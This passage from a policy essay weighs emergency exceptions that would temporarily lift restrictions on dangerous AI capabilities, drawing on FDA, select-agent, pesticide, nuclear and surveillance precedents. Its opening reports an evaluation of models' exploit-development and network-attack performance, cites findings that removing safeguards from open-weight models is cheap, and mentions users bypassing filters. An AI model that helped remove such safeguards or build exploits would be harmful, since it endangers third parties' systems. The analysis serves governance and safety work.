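How much weaker the fallback is depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American government evaluation from July 2026 of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In one test, models had to develop exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running web code. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In another test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human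 expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven.

The evaluators ran the closed models with their outer safeguards off. An emergency exception would lift such safeguards too, so the comparison suits this decision, though it would mislead someone choosing between ordinary products. Both sides have released better models since July, so the figures show only the gap at that time. They also measure attack skills, so the gap would matter to a defender who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable but might not matter to one who needs a timeline of an intrusion.

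### What open models imply about the risk of a release

The relevant risk of a release is its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what attackers can already do. RAND, an American research institute, found in 2026 that several open-weight models were about as capable as frontier models and that removing their safeguards was easy and cheap. If a malicious user can get similar help without being monitored, lending a restricted model to a known laboratory for a week and logging every request seems to add little danger.

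That inference is sound within the limits of RAND's evidence, which comes from tests of biological risk and covers only part of the path to an attack. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says that getting information from a model is one small step, and that an attacker must still obtain materials, build and test an agent, and release it. Guerra adds that nobody can easily test the risk from end to end. Models described as "about as capable" may therefore differ in ways that matter in the laboratory. In cybersecurity, the tests of Kimi K3 showed a clear gap.

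Using open models to argue that an exception is safe has a further problem, because the benefit and the marginal risk both come from the restricted model's advantage over the open one. If the restricted model is barely better, releasing it adds little risk, but the defender gains little over using the open model. If it is much better, the defender gains a lot, but so would a thief or a dishonest user.

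Supervision can separate honest defenders from malicious users. A defender gets the full advantage of the better model, whereas a malicious user has to get past the vetting, act within a few days and avoid being noticed in the logs. The case for an exception therefore depends on how well the developer can select and monitor users. Open models lower the stakes but cannot make up for poor supervision. Guerra reaches a compatible conclusion and favours managed access, in which developers define precisely who counts as a legitimate user and give those users the most powerful tools.

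### Why not vet everyone now?

The best alternative to an emergency exception is wider standing access. If a developer would trust a hospital's virologist during an outbreak, it can check that person's identity, employer and record today, more carefully than it would in a crisis. By the time of the outbreak, the virologist will have used the model for months and will know where it makes mistakes. Nobody will have to argue about whether a trigger has occurred or approve access during the emergency.

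This argument is right for foreseeable users, so any exception should be much narrower. If a developer makes incident response firms or public health agencies wait for an emergency to get access, it has designed its ordinary programme badly.

The argument fails for users who can't be identified in advance, such as a small clinic that receives an outbreak's first patients, or two volunteers whose software turns out to run on half the world's servers. An exception doesn't make it possible to vet them instantly either, but its drafters can decide in advance who may vouch for such users, such as a national cyber agency or a health ministry, and how much these users may do before a full check is complete.

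The rival argument is also incomplete, because access should depend on the benefit of the capability as well as on trust in the user. Suppose that *B* is the benefit of giving a user the capability, *p* the chance that the user misuses it or loses control of it, and *H* the harm that would follow. A release is worthwhile when *B* is greater than *p* × *H*. In an ordinary week, the small clinic would gain almost nothing from an unrestricted virology model, so even a tiny *p* is too much. During an outbreak, *B* may be large enough to justify the same *p*, even though the clinic's staff are no more trustworthy than before. For the most dangerous capabilities, *H* may be so large that a developer could not justify standing access for anyone outside a handful of institutions.

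An emergency exception also limits how long organisations have access. If any of 200 utilities might one day need a restricted hacking model, giving them all standing access produces 200 × 365, or 73,000, organisation-days of exposure a year. If there are two incidents a year, each affecting ten utilities for two weeks, an exception produces 2 × 10 × 14, or 280. These numbers are invented, but the gap is wide with any plausible ones. In this example, a day of emergency access would have to be about 260 times as risky as a day of standing access before the exception became more dangerous overall.

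Emergency access would be riskier to some degree, because staff in a crisis are tired and hurried, and an intruder already inside the victim's network might take over the new account. A time limit stops a user from running more attacks, but a person who copies down a dangerous design on the first day keeps it after the account closes. Counting organisation-days therefore makes the exception look safer than it is in biology, where a single answer may contain all the information needed to cause harm.

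Vetting and access can happen at different times, which further weakens the rival case. A developer could vet the 200 utilities now, issue their accounts and leave the restricted capability off until a trigger occurs. This would allow careful vetting without a year of exposure. The utilities would lack daily practice, so the developer would have to let them train on harmless exercises. This dormant access is a form of emergency exception, and it is probably the best arrangement for foreseeable users whose ordinary work does not require the capability.

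### Ackerman's case for writing the powers down

Constitutional lawyers have long argued over whether a state should write exceptions into its rules before a crisis. Their debate concerns governments that detain people and suspend rights, which is quite different from giving a defender temporary access to a restricted AI capability, so each argument applies here only if its premises also hold here.

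After the attacks of 11 September 2001, *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposed letting a president or prime minister declare an emergency alone, but only for a week, or two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority of legislators could then extend it for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the following two 70%, and every later extension 80%. Opposition members would hold most seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with complete and immediate access to documents. Ackerman later wrote in The American Prospect that he was not committed to the particular figures.

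The rising majorities let an emergency continue when nearly everyone agrees that the danger persists, but otherwise end it. Ackerman preferred this to the fixed limit in Poland's constitution, which allows 90 days and one extension of 60. He argued that officials would be tempted to break the law if the danger outlasted a fixed limit. South Africa's constitution comes closer to his proposal, as it requires a 60% majority for later renewals. But the governing party there had won almost two thirds of the seats and could have renewed an emergency without other parties' votes.

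Ackerman assumes that attacks will recur too often for judges to correct each overreaction over the following decades, but not so often that the emergency never ends. The AI incidents of 2026 fit this pattern reasonably well. If serious attacks became continuous, defenders would need standing access. Ackerman also doubts that any legal structure could protect liberty under constant attack.

Another assumption is that the state will survive the attack, so that the main danger is emergency powers that outlast the panic. The comparison is weaker here because a developer cannot retrieve a working exploit or a virus design, whereas a government can free a detainee and pay compensation. Ending the exception on time therefore gives less protection, and the developer has to rely more on limiting what it releases in the first place.

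Ackerman's most important assumption is that written conditions restrain nobody unless someone else shares the decision. "Lawyers are cheap", he observes, and a president can always find one to stretch the wording. A phrase such as "major cyber incident" could be stretched just as easily. His remedy is harder to transfer to AI restrictions because it relies on a legislature, where an opposition may gain from ending an emergency. A developer and a user discussing renewal may both want to continue, since the developer keeps a customer and the user keeps a better tool. Requiring more approvals at each renewal would help only if they came from people with a reason to refuse, such as a biosafety regulator.

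### Gross's case for breaking the rule openly

Gross argues in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) for keeping exceptions out of the law. In an extreme case, an official who believes public safety requires breaking a rule should break it, admit this openly and let the public judge. The public may ratify the act, for instance through a law that protects the official from lawsuits, or may insist on resignation, damages or prosecution. Either way, the rule stays intact. Because officials cannot know beforehand how the public will judge them, Gross expects them to break rules only when the stakes are very high.

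Gross starts from the premises that emergencies call for extraordinary responses, that constitutional arguments have never much restrained governments facing them, and that emergency measures tend to spread into ordinary law. The last premise is the main reason for keeping exceptions unwritten. Gross rejects the "assumption of separation", his term for the belief that a society can keep its emergency measures apart from its normal rules.

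For AI, the problem is the point about weak restraint. An official can break a law and accept the consequences, but a nurse or a network engineer cannot do the same with a filter on a company's server, because the request fails. Users can only look for a bypass, usually in secret. Only the developer's staff can break the rule openly, so Gross's method depends on an employee willing to risk their career for a stranger's emergency.

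Breaking the rule and asking for forgiveness afterwards would have worked better against the June export-control order. Anthropic could have kept Mythos 5 running for American hospitals and power companies, accepted that some of their foreign employees would use it, and reported this to the Commerce Department. But it would have risked heavy penalties, which few company lawyers would recommend, and the deterrent that Gross values would probably have stopped even a justified breach.

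Gross also relies on voters, legislators and juries to forgive the official, and they must first learn what the official did. A private company has no electorate, and the victims of an intrusion often want secrecy. Ackerman objects that officials who make a virtue of lawlessness may not stop at one breach. *Departing from the Ordinary*, an article in the journal European Public Law, quotes a similar argument from Machiavelli. He warned that even if breaking the law does good at the time, the habit will soon serve bad purposes, so a republic should have a legal remedy ready for every emergency.

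No written exception can cover every emergency, and Gross's approach is most useful for those it misses. A developer could require any employee who lifts a restriction outside the agreed terms to report it immediately and defend the decision to people outside the company. For crises that drafters can foresee, Ackerman's approach fits AI better, because the person who needs the capability usually can't obtain it on their own.

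Gross also describes a "Business as Usual" model, in which the same rules apply in war and peace. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) takes a related position against Ackerman and objects to talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of peril. Gross credits the Business as Usual model with clear rules but thinks it too rigid when circumstances change radically. Standing access resembles this model in that its rules are clear but too rigid when the person in need is not on the list.

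### The normal state to which an exception returns

*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) distinguishes two types of emergency powers. In the first, the head of the executive both proclaims the emergency and uses the powers. Rules fixed in advance, and usually some check by the legislature, end the emergency. In the second, the legislature proclaims the emergency and the executive uses the powers. Both types are meant to restore the order that existed before.

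The typology assumes that there is a settled order to restore. Access to AI had no such order in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both reorganised their access programmes and kept releasing new models. An exception activated in September with a "return to normal" set for October might have returned its users to a tier that no longer existed. The terms of an exception should therefore specify which models, filter settings and accounts will apply after it expires, and what happens if the developer has changed them by then.

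It also helps to check whether a draft separates declaring an emergency from using the emergency power. If the same company declares the emergency, supplies the model and uses it to investigate its own incident, the arrangement resembles the executive type of emergency power, but without a legislature.

### The moral-hazard objection

An arrangement creates a moral hazard when it protects people from the consequences of their choices and so encourages worse ones. An emergency exception might do this to developers by making it easier for them to leave an excessive restriction in place. Anthropic narrowed its biology filter two months after launching Fable 5, when blocked users had no emergency route to the model. If there had been one, the users with the most urgent and sympathetic complaints would have taken it, and the company would have had less reason to hurry.

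In a shorter essay for the Boston Review, Gross describes the same mechanism in politics. The assumption of separation, he writes, makes people more willing to accept extraordinary measures because they expect the measures to end with the threat. In the AI case, people might instead accept severe everyday limits because they expect those limits to be lifted in an emergency.

The other half of the objection is that officials with an emergency procedure at hand will want to use it for middling crises. Ackerman, who favours written powers, states the same worry: "If you build it, they will come". Gross gives the example of Israel, whose governments made little use of their power to issue emergency regulations from the 1950s to the early 1970s, mainly for security. From 1974 they used it almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters, and one scholar found that the easy remedy had a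 "narcotic effect" on officials who would otherwise have had to negotiate.

The pressure to activate an AI exception could come from a minister who wants to look decisive, an important customer, or the developer's own sales staff. Ackerman's answer to the worry is that doing without written powers works only where serious emergencies are very rare. For AI this answer is incomplete, because the frequency of crises doesn't show whether each activation was necessary.

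When a review finds that a filter blocked harmless work, the developer should have to repair the filter by a fixed date. If the same organisation needs the exception twice for the same kind of task, it should receive standing access and stop using the emergency route. Publishing the number of activations and the rate of mistaken refusals would let outsiders notice if one was hiding the other. Under these rules, each activation would add to the pressure to change the restriction, rather than relieve it as the objection expects.

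One safeguard against political and commercial pressure is to separate the person who grants emergency power from the person who receives it. In the Roman Republic, a consul could appoint a dictator for up to six months but could not appoint himself. According to Ackerman, Rome had about 90 dictators in 300 years, and none stayed beyond the limit. Rome's rotating aristocrats had reasons, which a software company lacks, to resist a dictator who overstayed, so the record proves little about AI, but the rule is easy to copy.

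Requesting activation should carry some burden, at least a written justification and an interview afterwards. That burden must be limited, because responders will quietly download an unrestricted model if doing so endangers their careers less than asking for the exception.

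## Permissions that an authority opens by declaring an emergency

US law has contained emergency exceptions for dangerous products for decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can allow the use of medicines and tests before approving them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can exempt a laboratory from the rules on dangerous pathogens, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can allow pesticide uses that it has not registered. For each exception, an official must first find that there is an emergency or, in the FDA's case, that one may be coming.

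### How FDA authorises an unapproved product

The legal basis is section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, titled *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* in the U.S. Code. It makes the finding of an emergency, the declaration, and the release of any product three separate steps.

Three cabinet members can make the finding. The Secretary of Homeland Security can find a heightened risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack at home, the Secretary of Defense can find a similar risk to US forces, and the Secretary of HHS can find a public health emergency that affects national security or Americans abroad. A "significant potential" for such an emergency is enough. HHS can also rely on an earlier finding that an agent poses a material threat to the country, even if that finding is years old. HHS's *Declaration Regarding Emergency Use of In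 Vitro Diagnostics for Detection of Ebola* (2014), issued in August, relied on a finding that Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff had signed in September 2006.

The HHS Secretary then declares that circumstances justify emergency use, and publishes the declaration. Each product still needs its own authorisation, which FDA issues on the Secretary's behalf. FDA must conclude that the disease is serious or life-threatening, that it is "reasonable to believe" the product may be effective, that the known and potential benefits outweigh the risks, and that no adequate, approved and available alternative exists. FDA considers data from controlled trials if there are any, but it can authorise a product without them, whereas ordinary approval of a drug requires substantial evidence that it works.

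Some conditions are compulsory for an unapproved product, as far as the emergency allows. Health workers and patients must be told that the product has only emergency authorisation, what its risks are and what the alternatives are, and patients must be able to refuse it. Harmful effects must be monitored and reported, and the manufacturer must keep records that the government can inspect. FDA may also restrict who distributes the product, who administers it and to whom, and may require that data be collected on how well it works.

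An authorisation has no fixed end date and lasts until FDA revokes it or the Secretary ends the declaration. The Secretary must review it periodically and, after a year, explain to the manufacturer in writing what obstacles to full approval remain. These duties put some pressure on both parties but do not require the authorisation to end. The declarations under section 564 stayed in force when the separate public health emergency for COVID-19 expired in May 2023. The U.S. Code also commits these decisions to the agencies' discretion, which leaves courts little room to review them.

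Much of the work can take place before the declaration. FDA cannot authorise anything until the Secretary makes a declaration, but it "strongly encourages" companies to submit their data earlier, according to FDAnews' *Manufacturers Should Submit Data Now for Emergency Use Authorizations*. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) sets out the procedure for these "pre-EUA" (pre-emergency use authorisation) files. Governments can also move stocks into place before an emergency under a neighbouring provision, section 564B, which FDA's *Supporting Statement A* (2025) describes as pre-positioning authority. The dormant accounts suggested earlier for utilities would similarly put access to AI in place before an emergency.

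### February 2020: a declaration that held up testing

On 4 February 2020 HHS Secretary Alex Azar declared that circumstances justified the emergency use of tests for the new coronavirus, and FDA authorised a test made by the CDC the same day. Until then, FDA had generally not enforced its approval requirements against tests that a laboratory designed and ran itself. After the declaration, it expected those laboratories to obtain an authorisation before they tested patients. The declaration therefore let FDA authorise the CDC's test, but it also removed the freedom university and hospital laboratories ordinarily had to use their own tests without authorisation.

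This mattered more because one component of the CDC's test gave unreliable results. Public health laboratories found the problem soon after receiving the kits, and the CDC acknowledged it on 12 February. On 24 February the laboratories' national association asked FDA to let its members use their own tests. FDA agreed on 29 February, 25 days after the declaration. Its new policy (listed by its full title in LexisNexis' *FDA Emergency Use Authorizations*) let laboratories certified for highly complex testing start using a test once they had validated it, and gave them 15 business days to apply for authorisation.

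Section 564 did not require this delay, since nothing in it bans a laboratory's own test. The obstacle was FDA's enforcement policy, which the agency could have relaxed on the day of the declaration. FDA had a reason to be strict, because a bad test sends infected people home, and the CDC's failure showed that even an expert laboratory can produce one. It is hard to say how many infections the delay caused, because the CDC's narrow criteria for who should be tested and supply shortages also held back testing. Once the route was open, it could handle many tests. By 7 May FDA had authorised tests from 44 manufacturers, according to ProPharma Group's *FDA Emergency Use Authorizations 101* (2020).

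HHS and FDA avoided the same gap during the 2022 mpox outbreak. *Monkeypox EUA declaration* (DiAngelo, 2022) reports that HHS's declaration for tests came out with FDA's guidance, templates for applicants and the first authorisation. Developers who intended to offer a test had 30 days to notify FDA. The catalogue record of FDA's *Policy for monkeypox tests to address the public health emergency* (2022) dates the guidance to 7 September and the Secretary's underlying finding to 9 August, so the authorities had four weeks to prepare the documents.

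An AI exception could easily repeat the mistake of 2020. If a developer activated an emergency programme with its own accounts and logging rules, and its staff then told security firms with standing access to apply again under the new terms, the firms best prepared to help would lose days. The exception should state that activating it does not reduce anyone's existing access.

### Hydroxychloroquine, 28 March to 15 June 2020

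HHS's declaration for medicines and vaccines took effect on 27 March 2020. One day later, FDA authorised two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for hospital patients with COVID-19 who could not join a clinical trial. The evidence came from laboratory experiments and scattered reports on small numbers of patients. President Trump had been publicly promoting hydroxychloroquine for more than a week.

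Rick Bright, who headed the HHS office that had requested the authorisation, later alleged in a whistleblower complaint that superiors had pressed for much wider access. He said the limit to hospital patients was a compromise meant to contain that pressure. If so, the option of a narrow authorisation let officials make a limited concession instead of choosing between full release and refusal, but it also allowed the use of a drug backed by weak evidence.

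FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days. It had concluded that the drugs were unlikely to be effective and that the risks, including serious heart problems, now outweighed any benefit. Ten days earlier, investigators in a large randomised British trial had announced that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients. Revocation ended the emergency release from the national stockpile, but doctors could still prescribe hydroxychloroquine because FDA had long since approved it for other diseases.

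The standard of evidence was low by design, and the revocation shows that FDA could correct an error within three months, though it relied on evidence that others had collected. Section 564 does not treat emergency use as a clinical investigation, and it makes conditions on collecting effectiveness data optional. Doctors could therefore treat patients for weeks without anyone learning whether the treatment worked. An AI exception carries the same risk if its logs record only possible misuse. Whoever decides on renewal will also want to know whether the restricted model solved problems that the ordinary one could not, and someone has to collect that information from the first day.

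### The first vaccine, 20 November to 11 December 2020

Pfizer and BioNTech applied for emergency authorisation of their vaccine on 20 November 2020. The FDA's outside advisers met in public on 10 December, and the FDA authorised the vaccine the next day, 21 days after the application.

Those three weeks were the last stage of a much longer process. The declaration that made an authorisation possible was eight months old. The companies had completed most of a trial with about 44,000 participants, and FDA had told developers in October what evidence it expected, including a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose. The reviewers could therefore spend their time on the results instead of arguing about what counted as proof.

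The same emergency declaration covered hydroxychloroquine, which was authorised within a day on thin evidence, and the vaccine, which was authorised after a large trial. The outcome depended on the decision about each product. An AI exception should likewise not let a declaration unlock every restricted model at once. If the developer has already trained and tested the less restricted version of a model and agreed the terms of use, people only have to decide whether the incident calls for that model, which they can do in hours.

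### The exemption for dangerous pathogens

The select agent rules are the closest precedent for AI, because they control material that can be used for both research and attacks. *Select Agents and Toxins*, a part of the Code of Federal Regulations, lists the viruses that cause smallpox, Ebola and Lassa fever, among other agents. Outside an emergency, a laboratory that wants to keep a listed agent must register and pass inspection, everyone with access must pass a security check based on government databases, and any transfer to another laboratory needs prior approval.

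*Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, the section of the U.S. Code behind these rules, lets the HHS Secretary exempt a person or organisation from some or all of the requirements. The Secretary must determine that they need the exemption to take part in time in the response to a public health emergency involving a listed agent. The emergency can be abroad and need not be formally declared. The exemption lasts at most 30 days, and the Secretary may extend it once, for another 30, after reviewing whether it is still necessary. After those 60 days, the Secretary cannot exempt the same person or organisation again for the same emergency.

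The provision is well drafted in several respects. It ties the exemption to a named participant and that participant's role in the response, and it lets the Secretary waive, for example, the inspection while keeping the security checks. HHS and the Department of Agriculture can each grant a matching exemption at the other's request, so that an emergency affecting both animals and people does not leave a laboratory exempt under one department's rules but bound by the other's. AI needs a similar arrangement whenever a developer's filter and a government order block the same work.

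It is less clear how a laboratory obtains the exemption. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions for overlap select agents and toxins* (2010), applicants had to fill in a form showing why the exemption was needed, and received a written decision. In 2014, HHS clarified that laboratories do not request the exemption for agents that affect both people and animals. The form, the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 5*, is now used only for investigational products, such as experimental vaccines. The Secretary now has to initiate the exemption, and may not know which small laboratories need it.

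Nobody seems to have published a case in which the 30-day exemption was granted for a human outbreak. Officials have used other tools in recent outbreaks:

- For mpox in 2022, laboratories could report all positive samples over 180 days on one form, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *2022 SA Grams* (2022) explains. The strain behind the US outbreak was already exempt from the rules.
- For Ebola and Marburg virus, the general rules still apply. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* on outbreaks, a laboratory that identifies either virus must destroy the material or send it to a registered laboratory within seven days, and needs approval before sending it.
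- For H5N1 bird flu, the Department of Agriculture relaxed its requirements for 180 days from 3 May 2024. Laboratories got a month for many tasks that usually had to be done in seven days, according to The Dairy Site's *US eases regulations for labs handling bird flu samples*.

In June 2024 the department replaced the bird flu measures with a three-year exemption for all H5 viruses. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exemption* (2024), the exemption is meant to let more laboratories research the disease. The department granted it under a separate power to make exemptions for "good cause". The programme's *Select Agents and Toxins Exemptions* notes that the department can use this power again when the three years are over.

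The most likely reason for this pattern is that the emergency exemption fits badly with real outbreaks, which often last longer than 60 days and involve many laboratories at once, whereas the exemption goes to one participant at a time. Most urgent needs also arise in diagnosis, which has a standing exemption that requires no emergency finding. It lets an unregistered laboratory hold a sample for seven days after identifying the agent, if the laboratory secures and reports the material. In the bird flu case, officials did not have to break the time limit, as Ackerman feared they might, because they had a lawful alternative with a three-year limit. A strict expiry in an AI exception will achieve little if the developer can grant the same access under a looser rule.

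The CDC teaching case *Ensuring Biosafety/Biosecurity during a Public Health Emergency* illustrates what a broad exemption might involve. In its invented scenario, an engineered SARS virus is spreading among schoolchildren in Los Angeles and San Francisco, and investigators suspect terrorists. Four local laboratories hold hundreds of samples that they are not allowed to keep. The registered laboratories are running out of storage space and want to hire technicians who have not had a security check. Students must advise the Secretary whether to let people without a security check handle the virus, let laboratories work before they meet the safety requirements, or drop the requirement for prior approval of transfers.

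Each option saves time at first, but the CDC might later have to follow up with hundreds of uninspected laboratories, trace thousands of samples and run hundreds of background checks. Later in the exercise, the attacker turns out to be a possible insider with expert knowledge of the virus, so waiving the security checks could admit the person they were meant to exclude. An AI developer faces the same problem in a real intrusion, when the person asking for emergency access may be using a stolen account.

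### Pesticide exemptions

EPA's pesticide exemptions involve lower stakes, but there is much more experience with using them. Under section 18 of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, EPA can let a state or federal agency permit an unregistered use of a pesticide. EPA's *Pesticide Emergency Exemptions* defines an emergency condition as an urgent, non-routine situation that requires the use of a pesticide. Farmers or researchers identify the problem, but only an agency can apply, so a public body has screened each request before EPA sees it.

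EPA checks whether the emergency is real, what the risks are to consumers, workers and the environment, and in most cases how far the use has progressed towards registration. It limits the permission to a defined area and period. If residues may remain in food, it also sets a temporary legal limit on them. Exemptions to prevent significant economic loss or environmental risk, or to protect public health, last up to a year, and exemptions against invasive species last up to three years. EPA tries to decide most of these requests within 50 days, according to EHS Daily Advisor.

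Because fifty days is too long to wait when insects are already destroying a crop, a state or federal agency can issue a crisis exemption itself, for up to 15 days, once EPA has confirmed that the required safety findings can be made. This makes the exemption a fast approval, unlike permissions in other fields to act without asking. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the agency's notice to EPA to describe the emergency, the pattern of use, the start and end dates, and the residues expected in the crop. EPA can review crisis exemptions afterwards and revoke an agency's authority to issue them.

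If the agency also files a full application, use may continue past the 15-day limit until EPA decides, however long that takes. This spares farmers from stopping halfway through a treatment because of a backlog at EPA, but it also lets a slow review prolong the exception. An AI exception with the same clause should set a final date on which access ends even if the reviewers have not reached a decision.

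Repeat exemptions are the main weakness of the system. EPA's *Pesticides; Emergency Exemption Process Revisions* (2006) gave applicants for certain repeat exemptions a simple way to certify that the emergency was continuing. This saves applicants from proving the same facts each year, but it is hard to reconcile with the definition of an emergency as non-routine.

The insecticide sulfoxaflor, which is highly toxic to bees, is a well-known example. A federal appeals court threw out its registration in 2015, and the narrower registration that EPA issued the next year left out cotton and sorghum. States kept obtaining emergency exemptions for those crops. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group that opposes the chemical, counted 11 states with such exemptions in 2019, ten of which had received them for at least four years in a row. EPA registered sulfoxaflor for both crops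 that summer. States had by then used the emergency procedure in place of ordinary registration for several years, though its defenders can say that the exemptions met farmers' needs until EPA made a proper decision.

In 2018, EPA's inspector general found that the pesticide office had no outcome measures to show how well its exemptions protected health and the environment, and that its controls over the data it collected were incomplete.

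### The three regimes compared

The pesticide regime has two rows because its crisis exemption follows a different procedure.

| Regime | Who opens it | What they must find | Main conditions | Length | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved medicines and tests | HHS Secretary declares; FDA authorises each product | Reasonable to believe it may work; benefits outweigh risks; no adequate alternative | Information for patients, right to refuse, reports of harm, records | No fixed limit | Revocation or end of the declaration |
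| Select agents | HHS Secretary | Exemption necessary for timely participation in the response | Whichever ordinary rules the Secretary leaves in force | 30 days, plus 30 once | Automatically |
| Pesticides, full exemption | EPA, at an agency's request | Urgent, non-routine need; acceptable risk | Defined area and use, residue limits | One year, or three against invasive species | On the end date, though a new request may follow |
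| Pesticides, crisis exemption | State or federal agency, with EPA's agreement | Immediate need; EPA can make the safety findings | Notice and later reports to EPA | 15 days, or until EPA decides on a full request | Automatically, or by EPA's decision |

### Recalling a service and recalling an answer

All three regimes release physical goods, and their rules for ending a release reflect this. Before ending a declaration, the HHS Secretary must give companies enough notice to take back or dispose of unused stock. Access to a hosted AI model is much easier to withdraw, because the developer can close an account within minutes, wherever the user is, and there is no stock to recover.

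The model's answers remain after the exception ends, though, and no developer can recall them. Pathogen samples also outlast an exemption, and they multiply, but an inspector can at least count the tubes in a freezer. Nobody can confirm that a laboratory's staff have deleted every copy of a text file. AI is therefore easier to control than a drug while the exception is in force, but its outputs are harder to remove afterwards.

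The FDA's method of granting permission early, on limited evidence, and revoking it if that proves a mistake suits tasks such as log analysis, whose results are of little use to outsiders. Revocation comes too late for an exploit for widely used software, which stays dangerous until most users have installed a fix, and that may take months. It also comes too late for a pathogen design, which may stay dangerous indefinitely.

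Ending a permission suddenly can also do harm. Section 564 lets a patient who has started an unapproved treatment continue it after the authorisation ends, if the doctor considers this necessary. An incident responder might need a similar allowance to finish a repair already under way. It should cover only the unfinished task, because a general extension would undo the expiry.

Unlike patients offered an experimental drug, most people put at risk by an AI release have no chance to refuse. A patient who accepts the drug bears most of the danger and hopes to benefit. When a developer releases a hacking model to one company, a mistake may harm the customers of another company that has never heard of the arrangement. A comparison of benefits and risks based on the FDA's therefore has to include harm to outsiders, and the select agent rules are the better model for deciding who may have access.

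FDA's requirement that there be no adequate, approved and available alternative can be applied to AI capabilities almost unchanged, but "available" has to mean available to the particular user at the time of need. The alternative will often be an open-weight model. Hugging Face might not have met the requirement in July because it had a local model, whereas a clinic without one probably would have.

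All three regimes lift a legal prohibition, but none requires a supplier to supply. They rely on companies usually wanting to sell. With AI, the developer itself often imposes the restriction, through a filter or an access programme, and a minister's declaration does not remove it. A government that wants its declaration to release a model needs a contract in which the developer has agreed to release it when an emergency is declared.

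The developer would probably ask for protection from lawsuits in return. Medicine has a precedent in the PREP Act, which lets HHS grant immunity for the use of emergency medical products, except in cases of willful misconduct. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page notes that immunity requires a separate declaration, so releasing a product does not automatically shield its maker. Separating immunity from release makes sense for AI too. Immunity may persuade a cautious company to take part, but it weakens the company's reasons to vet users carefully, and people harmed by a careless release would lose their claim to compensation.

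## Permissions to act first and answer for it afterwards

Under the rules on medicines, pathogens and pesticides, an official must agree before anyone may use the exception. A reactor operator or a pilot may have only minutes to act, so their rules let them depart from a rule first, then report and justify it afterwards. US surveillance law and hospital record systems work similarly, and the EU's AI Act takes the same approach.

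### Reactor operators and pilots

A US nuclear plant's licence contains technical specifications, which set detailed requirements such as which safety equipment must be working. In an emergency, section 50.54(x) of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) rules lets the operator depart from the licence if the action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety. The exception applies only if no permitted action that would adequately protect the public is "immediately apparent". If an engineer works out a week later that a permitted action would have been enough, the departure was still lawful, provided that the alternative was not apparent at the time.

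Paragraph (y) of the same section requires a licensed senior operator to approve the departure beforehand. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that a senior operator is the lowest rank that may give this approval. Senior operators have passed NRC examinations and hold personal licences that the regulator can revoke. A plant with fuel in its reactor must have one on duty at all times, so nobody has to search for someone to make the decision during an emergency. The equivalent rule in Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules published by eCFR, keeps the same test but also accepts approval by a "generally licensed reactor operator".

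Section 50.72 of the CFR (2021) requires the plant to notify NRC of such a departure as soon as practical and within an hour. A written report follows within 60 days. The commissioners voted 5–0 in July 1982 to propose the exception, as Chilk recorded in *STAFF REQUIREMENTS* (1982). The proposal's title presented it as a clarification of how licence conditions apply in an emergency. Without the exception, an operator might have had to choose between obeying the licence and protecting the public.

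Pilots have more freedom. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may deviate from any of the general flight rules as far as needed, without approval. According to eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot must send a written report only if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one. A pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must also tell the controllers as soon as possible and get a new clearance, as the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) explains.

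The pilot's freedom is easier to accept because the pilot is on board and shares the danger of a bad decision. Someone who asks an AI model for a working exploit usually risks other people's systems. The nuclear rule is therefore the better template for an AI exception. A named person, such as a hospital's head of security, would take the senior operator's role, and would need training and a deputy for nights and holidays.

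Both rules assume that the person in charge can physically do what the rule permits. An AI filter can prevent a user from acting at all, so a developer that wants to let users act first has to build an override into their accounts before the emergency.

### Emergency surveillance

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act normally requires the government to get a court order before it wiretaps a suspected spy or terrorist. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise the surveillance first. The Attorney General must determine that there is no time to get an order and that the facts would support one, and must tell a judge of the court when authorising the surveillance. The government then has to apply for the order as soon as practicable, and within seven days.

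In an emergency, surveillance can begin before the judge decides, but the legal standard stays the same. Rules that limit what agencies may keep and share about Americans also apply from the start. If no order arrives, the surveillance must end when the government has the information it sought, the judge refuses the application or the seven days are over, whichever comes first.

After a refusal, the government may not use the material as evidence in any trial or other official proceeding. It also may not use or disclose what it learned about Americans without their consent, unless the Attorney General approves because the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury. The ban on evidence is enforceable because a court decides what to admit. Nobody has similar control over what an AI user does with an exploit saved on a laptop. A contract could forbid the user to publish, sell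 or reuse the model's output outside the incident, but the developer could act on a breach only if it discovered one.

The 1978 act gave the government 24 hours to apply. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress extended this to 72 hours, and in 2008 it extended the limit again to seven days. Because a full application takes time to prepare, a longer limit may produce better ones, but it also lets surveillance that a judge would reject run for up to a week.

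Few counts of emergency authorisations are public. Attorney General John Ashcroft said in 2003 that he had approved more than 170 since the 2001 attacks, over three times as many as in the previous 23 years combined. A rarely used emergency power can therefore quickly become a regular tool, even when a cabinet member must personally approve each use. The increase does not prove misuse, because the threat had changed, and the figure does not show how often judges later refused an order.

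### Breaking the glass in hospitals

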